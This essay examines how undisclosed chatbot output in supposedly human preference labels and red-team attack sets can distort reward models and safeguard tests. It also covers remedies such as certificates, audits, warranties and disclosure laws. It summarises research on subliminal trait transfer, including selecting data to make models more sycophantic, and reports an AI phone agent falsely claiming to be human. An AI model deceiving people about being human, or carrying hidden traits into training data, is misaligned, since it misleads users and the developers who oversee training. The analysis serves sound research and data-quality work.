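Suppose a developer collects many comparisons of the same kind, in which answer A is long and full of caveats and answer B is short and direct. People prefer A 40% of the time, while a chatbot asked to judge prefers A 90% of the time. If a share h of the labels secretly comes from the chatbot, the share of labels that favour A is

0.4(1 − h) + 0.9h = 0.4 + 0.5h

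If hidden model output makes up 20% of the labels, A and B each win half. At 30%, A wins 55%, although most people still prefer B.

The reward model converts these shares into a gap between the scores of A and B, usually the log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)). People's own labels produce a gap of −0.41, so B scores higher. When 30% of the labels are hidden model output, the gap is +0.20 and A scores higher.

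Training the chatbot on these scores can magnify the error. In the textbook version, training maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the chatbot's original behaviour. The best solution multiplies the original odds of writing in style A by e^(gap/β). The last column of the table assumes that the chatbot originally used both styles equally often and that β is 0.1.

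| Hidden share | Labels favouring A | Score gap | Answers in style A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |

This chatbot would have learned to write almost only direct answers if people had made all the preference labels, but it mostly writes long answers when 30% of the labels are model output sold as human-made.

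Careless workers do less damage of this kind. Someone who clicks at random chooses A half the time, so if 30% of the labels are random, 43% favour A and B still scores higher. Random clicking weakens a preference but can't reverse it. A chatbot's labels may be more accurate on average than random ones and still do more harm here, because its errors all go in the same direction.

Buying more labels doesn't help either. With 1,000 labels and a hidden share of 30%, the developer would estimate support for A at 55%, give or take about 3 points, and so would be quite confident of the wrong answer.

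These figures are invented, and a gap between 40% and 90% is extreme. If people choose A with probability p and the chatbot chooses it with probability m, the majority switches to A only when the hidden share exceeds (0.5 − p) / (m − p). If the chatbot chose A only 60% of the time, more than half of the labels would have to be laundered. If it usually chose B, as people do, laundering could make the gap too large or too small but couldn't reverse it. The harm therefore depends on how model judges differ from people.

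### How model judges differ from people

Differences between model and human labels are modest on clear-cut comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models with human experts on 2,391 pairs of answers. Excluding pairs that the experts called a tie, the models' choices matched the experts' 79% to 85% of the time. But the models scored only 0.38 to 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

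Norman and colleagues attribute this difference to chance agreement, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. They describe the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie) as balanced, so chance agreement should be about a third, and 85% agreement should give a kappa of nearly 0.8. Ties probably account for much of the rest, with models picking a winner where the experts had no preference. A developer would want to know that people don't care which answer they get, and a label copied from a model hides this.

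Some well-known biases in how models judge answers have faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, changed one irrelevant feature of a comparison at a time and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same comparison. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two older models, but at most 6% for five models from 2026. The oldest model favored padded answers, while the newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to reject the better answer.

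Other biases remain. An emotional tone swayed the newer models as easily as the older ones, and an invented citation could lead them to reject the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear and that distrusting a fake citation may be sensible, so some of these effects may not be bias.

Model judges differ in how they rate longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models favoured longer answers even when the extra text was filler, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The direction of the error in a dataset of model labels sold as human could therefore depend on which chatbot the workers used most.

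Models also tend to favour answers from their own family. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may win on merit. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Across four families of open models, a judge from the same family supported an answer 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges, with an average of 6.7 points. Adjusting for blind human labels didn't reduce the effect. Answers were also about twice as predictable, per token, to judges from the same family, which may partly explain the preference.

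If 20% of a dataset's labels came from such a judge, they would move the overall result by only about 1.3 points, but that could still matter to a developer choosing between two nearly equal versions of its model. *UDA* (2025) found that self-preference varies by model. Relative to other judges, some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90%, and others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

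When a worker uses a chatbot to grade single answers rather than compare two, the grades may be too generous. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with these error rates would approve about 88% of a batch in which only 60% was valid.

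Lukassen and colleagues found little reason to expect that mistakes will cancel out if workers use different chatbots. The prompts that misled the 2026 chatbots also misled eight specialised judging models, with a correlation of 0.95. Some of these models were developed from the same earlier models, which may explain part of the correlation. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a study of rubric grading in which other models repeated about 96% of one judge's most confident mistakes.

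### Workers who look at the chatbot first

Workers who ask for a chatbot's opinion before forming their own may produce much the same labels as workers who copy it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, workers chose which themes appeared in quotations from community discussions. Without help, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%.

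The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the speakers from the dataset. Of 200 quotations about health and vaccination, workers without help found four in which someone based a decision on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its labels had not changed.

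People are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when rejecting it takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. Preference tasks that require a typed justification may have the same effect, because a worker who disagrees with a chatbot's choice has to write a new reason instead of using the one the chatbot supplied.

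Neither experiment involved preferences between chatbot answers, and the researchers in both supplied the suggestions openly. But if 30% of workers labeling preferences looked at the chatbot's choice and adopted it half the time, the average label would shift as much as if 15% of the labels were laundered outright. In the example, support for A would rise from 40% to 47.5%. A ban on copying might not prevent this, because these workers may sincerely believe they chose for themselves.

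Hidden model output may even score better on ordinary quality checks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, all five workers agreed on 8% of labels without help and on 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance. A vendor that measures quality by agreement would have rated the second batch much better. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that agreement can't establish whether labels measure what they should, because people can make the same mistake.

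Some disagreement among annotators is also worth keeping. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, concludes that the field often treats real differences between people as noise. For example, annotators are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. If chatbot output replaces some of their judgments, a developer may never learn that the groups differ.

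Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer answer A, and a chatbot always prefers it. If a third of the workers in each group copy the chatbot, the recorded figures become 87% and 47%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 points to 40, and the second group, which strongly prefers B, appears almost evenly split. In general, if a share h of each group copies the chatbot, the gap shrinks by that same share, whichever answer the chatbot prefers.

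The records would still list workers from both groups. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) uses the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that makes a dataset look representative without making it so. Its example is a facial recognition evaluation that used generated faces. Adding more varied faces could answer critics without capturing how real people look. A preference dataset could have the same problem even if every listed worker is real. A developer that pays for labels from 30 countries may receive labels that one chatbot produced, recorded under 30 nationalities. Because workers' accounts can be rented, the nationalities may be false too.

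### Attacks that a chatbot would think of

The evidence on red-team data is more indirect. No published experiment seems to have secretly mixed model-written attacks into a human red-team dataset and measured the effect on the resulting safeguard.

Model-written attacks may be as strong as human-written ones. A program can try thousands of variations overnight, so it may find a working attack more cheaply than a contractor can. Contractors are more likely to have an advantage in variety, because they know local slang, remember tricks from online forums and have odd ideas of their own. Suspected chatbot users submitted summaries and survey answers that were more alike than other people's, and their attacks may be too, especially if many workers type similar requests into the same chatbot. The chatbot may also refuse to write serious attacks, so the worker could end up submitting mild ones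 that most safeguards already stop.

A developer may use a model to generate many attacks, train its safeguard to resist them, and then buy human-written attacks to find out what its own set missed. If the contractors use a similar chatbot, the purchased attacks are likely to have the same gaps, and the safeguard will do well on them because it was trained on attacks like them.

Suppose the safeguard stops 99% of chatbot-written attacks and 90% of human ones. In a test with 1,000 human attacks, 100 would get through. If 600 of the 1,000 secretly came from a chatbot, only 46 would. The measured failure rate would fall from 10% to 4.6% even though the safeguard had not improved, and a developer that compared this test with an earlier, all-human one would think it had made progress. If chatbot-written attacks succeeded more often than human ones, the safeguard would look weaker against people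 than it is.

Near-duplicates cause another error. Suppose the safeguard stops all 600 chatbot-written attacks. If the attacks were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of such attacks would succeed. But if they are variations on 30 ideas, and the safeguard treats each variation alike, the developer has only 30 independent tests and can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of such ideas would succeed.

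When model output replaces human attacks in a red-team set, rare ideas are the easiest to lose. If one human attack in 500 uses a trick that no chatbot suggests, a set of 1,000 human attacks has a 14% chance of containing no example of it. If half of the set is model output passed off as human, the chance rises to 37%. The developer would still have 1,000 attacks and no sign that anything was missing.

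### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Model output can also change a model trained on it in ways that nobody could notice by reading the output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used the lists to train a second model, the student. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before training. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the general-purpose model from which developers make more specialised versions.

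A teacher model that favors cats differs from its base model by small changes to its internal numbers, or weights. Those changes also slightly alter which numbers it writes in a list. A student that starts from the same base weights can imitate the lists by making similar changes, which also make it favor cats. A student with different weights would usually need different changes to imitate the lists, so there is less reason to expect it to favor cats.

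Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in models trained with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in a small model after training all its weights.

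Tang and colleagues also found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student came from different model families, 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger models from the OLMo and Qwen families. A shared base seems to help a great deal but not to be strictly necessary.

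*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pass on a trait through its choices alone. A neutral student wrote lists of numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal chose between them. Both were copies of the same model. Training on the choices moved the student towards the judge's favourite, and reversing the choices moved it away, though the results varied from animal to animal. The researchers calculated which list became most probable when they told the judge to love the animal, instead of asking it which list it liked. This probably produces a much stronger signal than a worker's chatbot would.

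A judge model's numerical scores can also pass its traits to models trained on them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to earn high scores from a judge with a hidden favourite animal. They detected transfer of this preference at their main statistical threshold in 17 of 46 valid set-ups, and the effects were small. They detected none when the judge and the trained model came from different model families. When they used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the trained models picked up those tendencies in some cases.

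Real preference data can also carry hidden traits across model families if someone selects it to do so. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used one model to pick 25,000 comparisons out of 740,000, favouring those whose labels a flattering version of the model would be more likely to choose. Training on these comparisons made other models more prone to flattery than training on a random selection did. This is closer to sabotage than to a worker saving time, but it shows that choices between ordinary answers can carry a trait.

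Laundered data is most likely to carry a trait this way when workers use a chatbot that shares a base model with the model being trained. The two might share one when contractors on an OpenAI project consult ChatGPT, or when workers use a Qwen chatbot to label data for a company that is adapting the same Qwen model. They wouldn't if the developer had since switched to a new base model, and outsiders often don't know which products share one.

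The chatbot must also have a trait that the developer doesn't want, and enough of the data must come from that chatbot. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same effect with numerical labels for images, and transfer could increase as the student trained on more of the teacher's labels. A small share of hidden output from several different chatbots would probably transmit little.

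The risk is most plausible when a developer is trying to correct its own chatbot. Suppose it finds that the current version flatters users and trains a replacement from the same base model. If contractors ask the current version to choose the better answers, some of the flattery could return through their labels. Most of it would probably return because a flattering chatbot prefers flattering answers. The developer could detect that preference by reading the data, but not a trait hidden in unrelated answers, so it is safer to test the trained model for flattery.

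### Evidence from real datasets

Nobody outside the developers seems to know how much model output their preference datasets contain. The Prolific chat histories show that workers use ChatGPT for ratings and choices, but those workers were taking part in academic studies.

Anyone can download open datasets and look for hidden model output in them. OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, forbade contributors to submit text from other models. There doesn't seem to be a reliable published estimate of how many obeyed. The rule alone is weak evidence that they did, since telling crowdworkers not to use AI barely reduced its use when nothing else made it harder. Volunteers have less reason to cheat than people paid per item, though they may still want to save effort. A researcher could run a modern detector over the conversations, but this would not show whether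 a person or a model chose the rankings.

The harm to a finished chatbot is also unmeasured. Experiments have shown that model judges are biased, that people follow a model's suggestions, and that labels can pass some traits from one model to another. But no published study seems to have tested whether people prefer a chatbot trained on honest labels to one trained on partly laundered labels. The reward-model example shows how laundering could reverse a preference, but not how often this happens.

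### The reply from openly AI-labelled data

Developers already train good models on preference labels that are openly AI-generated, so some hidden AI labels in a dataset may do little harm. The agreement figures partly support this. Awuni and colleagues had two researchers judge the same 400 comparisons, and their kappa was 0.48, about the same as the better models' agreement with experts in the study by Norman and colleagues. The two studies used different comparisons, so the match could be a coincidence, but a model may differ from a person about as much as two people differ from each other.

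Human and chatbot labelers are still not interchangeable. When two people disagree, a third may side with either, so labels from a large group will show what most of them prefer. Adding more copies of a chatbot doesn't show this, because the copies all take the same side when people disagree with it.

A developer that openly uses a model to label data can also limit the damage. As with other synthetic data, it can choose the model and give the output less weight, and it can show the model each pair in both orders. Lukassen and colleagues note that averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders removes position bias by construction. With laundered labels, the developer can't do any of this, and the supposedly human labels it would check them against may also be laundered. The success of disclosed AI labelling is therefore good evidence that model labels can be useful, but weaker evidence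 that hidden ones are harmless.

An experiment could separate the harm done by chatbot labels from the harm done by hiding their origin. Supervised workers without access to a chatbot would label perhaps 50,000 comparisons. Researchers would then replace 20% of the labels with ones from workers who used whatever chatbot they liked. The first team would train chatbots on this mixture believing that people had made every label. The second would use the same mixture but know which labels came from chatbots, so it could adjust for them. The third would train on the original human labels. The difference between the first and third teams' chatbots would measure the total harm, and the difference between the first and second would measure the harm from not knowing which labels came from chatbots.

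Supervised people would have to judge the results, because a model judge might favour chatbots trained on labels like its own. Detecting a fall from 50% to 48% in how often people prefer a chatbot would take about 4,900 independent judgments. Each team should also train several chatbots, because training runs can differ by chance. The researchers should report results separately for different groups of people and for comparisons on which chatbots and people tend to disagree, because averaging in the easy comparisons could hide the damage.

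The same design would work for red-team data. One team would train its safeguard on human attacks, and another would train on a mixture of human and model-written attacks that it believed to be entirely human. New attackers, supervised to ensure they didn't use chatbots, would then try to defeat both safeguards. The researchers could compare each safeguard's actual failure rate with the rate its developers expected from their own tests.

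## Whether certificates and disclosure laws can make honesty pay

Honest sellers could stay in the market if buyers paid more for items with proof of human origin. In the lemons model's invented figures, a human-made item costs $30 to make and is worth $60 to a developer, while an AI-generated item costs $1 and is worth $10. Suppose certified items sell for $60 and all others for $10. A seller who writes and certifies an item earns $30 minus the cost of certification. The same seller could earn $9 by selling AI output openly, so certifying is worthwhile only if it costs at most $21. A cheat who certifies AI output gets $60 instead of $10, so cheats stay out only if faking the certificate costs at least $50.

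The $21 limit also makes sense for the market as a whole. A human-made item is worth $30 more than it costs, and a model-made item is worth $9 more. If proof costs more than the $21 difference, buyers and sellers do better by trading model output openly.

Punishment counts towards the cost of faking. Suppose forging the evidence is free, but the certifier catches a share d of the fakes. Each time this happens, the cheat goes unpaid for the item and also loses L in fines or future work. Cheating stops paying when

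d × (60 + L) ≥ 50

If the certifier catches five fakes in six, going unpaid is enough to deter cheats. L must be at least $190 if it catches one in five, and at least $940 if it catches one in twenty.

The cheat must also face this cost on every item, because a one-off cost can be spread over as many items as buyers will take. The thief who dealt with AlgorithmWatch's reporters wanted a total of $150 for a verified account. If buyers required no other proof, a cheat would recover that $150 after three items.

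### Who pays the certifier

Sellers usually pay for certificates, and a certifier that turns a seller away loses the fee, perhaps to a more lenient rival. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so the fee alone may not explain the result.

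A data certifier could work the same way if several developers paid into a fund that assigned auditors to vendors. A single developer has less reason to pay for audits, since its rivals would learn for free which vendors were honest. It may also prefer not to know whether data it has already used was synthetic.

### What existing schemes attest

The main provenance schemes were not designed to stop laundering. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Walmart, publishes standards for companies that buy or share data. The standards list the facts that should accompany a dataset, such as its source, when and how it was generated, and what the buyer may do with it. The supplier provides these facts, and the standards themselves include no way to verify them, so a supplier whose workers have deceived it will record the wrong method in good faith.

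Academic researchers often publish a datasheet with a dataset, describing who collected the data, how they did it and what they paid any workers, but readers mostly have to trust them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group, checks such information independently. In 2023 it traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 public text datasets, and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for roughly 70% and often got it wrong for the rest. The volunteers relied on public datasets and the papers describing them, so they could not check a vendor's private deliveries in the same way.

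The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, has a technical standard for recording how individual files were made. A camera or editing program attaches this record to the file and signs it with a secret key. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the file, so a buyer's software can detect later changes. Several camera makers and AI companies use the standard. It could help a company such as Kled, which buys photos from strangers, but a signature shows only which device or program made the record. Someone can still get a valid signature by photographing a screen that displays a generated image. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera hadn't taken.

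Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies AI companies that have permission to use their training data. Each company pays a fee and sends a written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews. Many of its early customers made AI music. The certificate covers licensing but not whether a person made the data, so a developer could hold a valid licence for every item it bought and still have bought chatbot answers from people who claimed to have written them.

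Marks for human authorship address the problem more directly. The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, lets authors put a "Human Authored" logo on a book if they declare that they wrote it themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking. Readers can look the book up in a public register. The Guild relies on the author's word, backed by its legal rights over the logo. This arrangement gives a well-known novelist a reason to be honest, but it would do less to deter an anonymous seller whom nobody checks.

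Sellers can invent their own labels for free. 404 Media's *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI* describes Research Gold, a website that offers to write reviews of medical literature. Eight of its supposed experts don't exist, and their portraits are AI-generated. The site also listed real researchers, apparently copying their photos from LinkedIn. One of them, Jenny Berrio, said she had never agreed to be listed and had no relationship with the company. When the reporter called, an AI agent named Sarah said, "Yep, I'm a real person". The company quoted $1,900 for a review of how blogging affects children under five.

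The reporter didn't buy the review, so the article doesn't prove that a model would have written it, but it leaves little reason to believe the label. A customer could have found the problem by contacting the listed experts. A data vendor's customers usually can't contact the workers because they don't know their names.

Vague answers can be nearly as useless as false ones. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines what AI companies tell public agencies that are considering their products. One company, asked about training data, said its staff had curated "proprietary training datasets" from in-house and commercial sources, using methods that exceeded best practice. The paper uses this answer as an example of the lowest score on a three-point scale because it contained no real information about the data.

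Identity checks are the most common safeguard on data-work platforms. The platform or a specialist firm compares a worker's passport with a live photo. This shows who opened the account, but not who did the tasks or whether they used a chatbot. The checks still make it harder for a dismissed worker to return, which raises L.

### Warranties and audit rights

A developer can also protect itself through its contract with the vendor. In a warranty, the vendor promises that people made the data and accepts liability if they didn't. An audit right lets the developer, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's records. Contracts between large developers and vendors are mostly private, so outsiders don't know how common these terms are.

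If a vendor warrants only that it knows of no model output in its data, it has a reason not to look for any. An unqualified warranty that there is none makes the vendor liable even when its own workers have deceived it. This seems fair, since the vendor can monitor them and the developer usually can't.

Refunding only the items an auditor catches is a weak deterrent. Suppose a vendor sells 10,000 items as human-made at $60 each, but 1,000 are model-written, which saves the vendor $29,000. An auditor examines 300 items at random, using a method that catches 60% of the model-written ones. The sample should contain about 30 model-written items. The auditor will catch about 18 of them, and the vendor will refund about $1,080.

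The deterrent becomes much stronger if the contract applies the sample's result to the whole delivery. The auditor found that 6% of the sample was laundered, so the vendor owes 6% of $600,000, or $36,000, which is more than it saved. At these prices, the clause deters laundering if the method catches at least 48% of laundered items, even though the auditor checked only 3% of the delivery. The auditor would also have to allow for false flags, as in the earlier audit formula. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, already estimates overpayments to doctors from samples. The clause won't work against a vendor that can't pay.

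### What the outside check of Frank's customers covered

Buyers can hire an outside firm and still learn almost nothing about where the data came from. In 2021 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $175 million for Frank, a start-up that helped students apply for financial aid. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, claimed it had 4.25 million customers when it had fewer than 300,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Charlie Javice*, describes how she got the false number past the bank's checks.

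JPMorgan wanted to know how many customers Frank had and what information the company held about each. Javice first asked Frank's director of engineering to generate a larger dataset from the real one. He refused, saying he didn't want to do anything illegal. She then hired an outside data scientist, telling him the real records were a random sample of about 4 million. He had about three days to create the rest. His invoice for $13,300 described the work in detail, and Javice asked him to replace it with one for $18,000 with a single line for data analysis.

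Javice objected to giving the bank her customers' details, citing privacy, so she and the bank agreed to send the file to Acxiom, a marketing-data company. According to JPMorgan Chase's civil complaint (2022), Javice asked the data scientist whether fake email addresses would "look real with an eye check". He replied that they would look fake, so the two used meaningless identification codes instead. The bank had accepted codes in place of email and home addresses to protect privacy.

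In an email on 1 August, JPMorgan asked Javice to validate the integrity of each kind of information "to the degree reasonable". But according to the criminal complaint, nobody asked Acxiom to check whether the records were authentic or accurate. Acxiom only counted the records and calculated how many of the fields were filled in. It received the file on the morning of 5 August and had a report ready that afternoon, confirming that there were 4,265,085 customer accounts. Javice authorised the report's release to the bank, told Acxiom not to share any more background and asked it to delete the data.

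The check cost $1,695, about a thousandth of 1% of the purchase price, according to Van Voris and Levitt's *JPMorgan set to relive ‘huge mistake’ at Javice fraud trial* (2025). An expert hired by Javice's co-defendant, Olivier Amar, called the check "surprisingly limited". Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Chose Not to Verify Javice’s User Data, Witness Says* (2025) reports an Acxiom executive's testimony that JPMorgan had twice turned down chances to verify the customer numbers. The executive who led the bank's review testified that almost 350 people had worked on it and that she had trusted Javice "100%" about the number of customers, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan thought BofA wanted to buy Javice's firm, banker says*.

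Acxiom could probably have exposed the fraud by calling just 20 of the listed phone numbers and asking whether the person had used Frank. At most 7% of the records could have belonged to real customers, so it could have expected only one or two to say yes. Acxiom could have made these calls without giving the bank anyone's name.

Javice and Amar also bought data on 4.5 million real students for $105,000, and after the sale Javice passed it off as Frank's customer list. A check for invented names would have missed the deception because these people existed. JPMorgan discovered the problem when it sent 400,000 test emails and very few people opened them, according to Today's General Counsel's *Maybe They Are Avatars* (2023). The emails exposed the deception because they required actual customers, but a developer that trains on synthetic answers sold as human-made may never get such a clear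 signal.

A jury convicted Javice and Amar of fraud in March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison* reports that Javice must forfeit $22.4 million and, with Amar, repay $287.5 million. Frank had warranted in the sale contract that, to its knowledge, its management had committed no fraud. JPMorgan later cited this promise in its lawsuit, but the promise hadn't stopped the people who made it from lying.

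A developer buying training data could make the same mistake as Frank's buyer. If an outside firm reports that a delivery contains 10,000 answers with every field complete, it has checked about as much as Acxiom did. The developer needs someone to contact a random sample of the workers and ask them to show how they wrote particular answers.

### Whom the law binds

Disclosure laws mostly apply to developers, who may themselves have been the victims of laundering. Contract and fraud law can reach the vendor.

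| Rule | Who must comply | If a worker has deceived everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Developer | Its published summary may be wrong, and the vendor has no duty under the law |
| EU training-content summary | Developer | The same |
| China's rules on annotation | Developer | The developer should have checked a sample of the labels |
| Fraud law | Anyone who knowingly deceives | Only the worker is liable |
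| Unqualified warranty | Vendor | The vendor must compensate the developer |

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Civil Code section 3111, developers must publish a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought them. Section 3110 defines training to include testing and fine-tuning, so preference labels and red-team data should count. It defines a developer as someone who makes or substantially modifies an AI system for the public, which excludes vendors that only sell data.

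The last of the 12 topics is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. Nearly every large developer openly does, so it will answer yes whether or not some of its human data was laundered. The definition also fits laundering poorly. It covers using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics, and it isn't clear that a worker who pastes a legal question into a chatbot has done that.

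The published summaries are brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information that human trainers provide or generate, and says in one sentence that the company also uses synthetic data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is slightly more helpful because it separates datasets the company commissioned from those it made with synthetic data, but a commissioned dataset isn't necessarily human-made. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found Anthropic's summary more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's, but concluded that none of the three was specific enough to change how developers use training data.

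Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, noticed that Anthropic's summary looked like Claude's work, and the detector Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated. Johnston puts the chance that this is right at about 99.99%, based on a claimed false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. A false-alarm rate doesn't give that probability, as the earlier examples of flags showed, but the conclusion is probably correct. AB 2013 doesn't forbid a model from writing the summary. Johnston's objections to the summary's content are more serious. For example, it gives the size of the training data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had used 15 trillion for a model in 2024. Smaller companies may copy this vagueness. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that many developers seem to have waited to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish.

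Elon Musk's company xAI is suing to overturn California's AI data disclosure law. In its December 2025 lawsuit, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation's brief in the appeal, argues that the public needs more information about how AI systems work.

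*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeal court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime. AB 2013 sets no penalty, and the law firm Perkins Coie notes that a legislative analysis expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Even if California wins, the high-level summary the law requires won't show which answers in a purchased dataset came from a chatbot.

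The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to fill in an official template about their training content. For text, they report the size as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. OpenAI chose the largest range for GPT-6 Astra and described a mixture that includes synthetic data and human-generated text. A purchase of 100,000 expert answers, at 1,300 tokens each, would be about 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens. The developer could knowingly pass off synthetic answers as human-written, or be deceived into buying them, without changing anything in this part of the form.

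The template also has a section for private datasets from other companies. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes scoring each field on criteria that include whether it is complete, accurate and consistent with the developer's other documents. An outsider can see whether a field is empty, but has little chance of checking a claim about who wrote a private dataset. Developers must separately describe synthetic data that they generated or had others generate for them, but they won't include answers they believe people wrote.

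China comes closer to regulating annotation work directly. Its 2023 rules on public generative AI services require developers to write clear instructions for annotators, train them and check a sample of their labels for accuracy. A chatbot's labels could pass that check, so it doesn't show that a person did the work. Under separate rules in force since September 2025, AI services must mark generated content, with a visible notice in many cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata. These rules also forbid anyone to remove the marks maliciously, which could apply to a worker or vendor who strips them before delivery. But the metadata is stored in the file, so it is lost when someone copies text from a chat window into a form.

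Existing fraud law covers deliberate laundering. US prosecutors charged Javice with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by false claims, and brought a related conspiracy charge against the executives behind Op4G and Slice. A vendor that knowingly bills chatbot answers as human work could also face a wire fraud charge, but it would be difficult to prove what the vendor knew. Consumer law helps with false advertising, and the FTC has acted against a company that overstated its AI detector's accuracy. But a consumer agency is unlikely to prioritize a private contract between a vendor and a large developer.

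Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that regulators should focus on a dataset's risks rather than whether it is real or synthetic. In their view, simulated data can be reliable if its makers know the rules behind what they are simulating, such as the laws of gravity, and data based on real records can mislead if its makers don't know those rules. This is a good argument for judging disclosed synthetic data by how its makers produced it, but it doesn't excuse a seller who lies about having produced it. The Frank records may have closely resembled the real customers, yet they were passed off as almost 4 million other people who didn't exist.

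### Objections to certificates

Certification could drive out the small sellers it is meant to protect. If a certificate costs $2,000 a year, a vendor who sells 1,000 items a year pays $2 for each, while a chemist who sells 50 pays $40, which is above the $21 limit. The chemist would need to sell at least 96 items a year to stay within it. Once most honest sellers have certificates, buyers may also assume that anything without one came from a chatbot. A platform or cooperative could spread the cost by certifying many small sellers together, though each member would then depend on the others' honesty. A fee per item would be simpler, and the buyer could pay it.

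Collecting proof also threatens workers' privacy, as the lawsuits against Mercor illustrate. Vendors could reduce the risk by keeping keystroke logs and screen recordings on the worker's own device and sending only their digital fingerprint when the worker submits an item. If an auditor later selects that item, the worker hands over the records, and the auditor checks that they match the fingerprint. Most records would never leave the device, and the worker could delete them after a fixed period. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody changed the records after delivery, but the worker could still have faked them before then.

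Keystroke logs can't support a certificate on their own, because cheats can forge them. Retyping a chatbot's 600-word answer at 40 words a minute takes 15 minutes, which is worth $22.50 to someone who could earn $90 an hour. That is less than half the $50 needed to keep cheats out. A program that imitates human typing would cost even less per item, because the cheat could reuse it.

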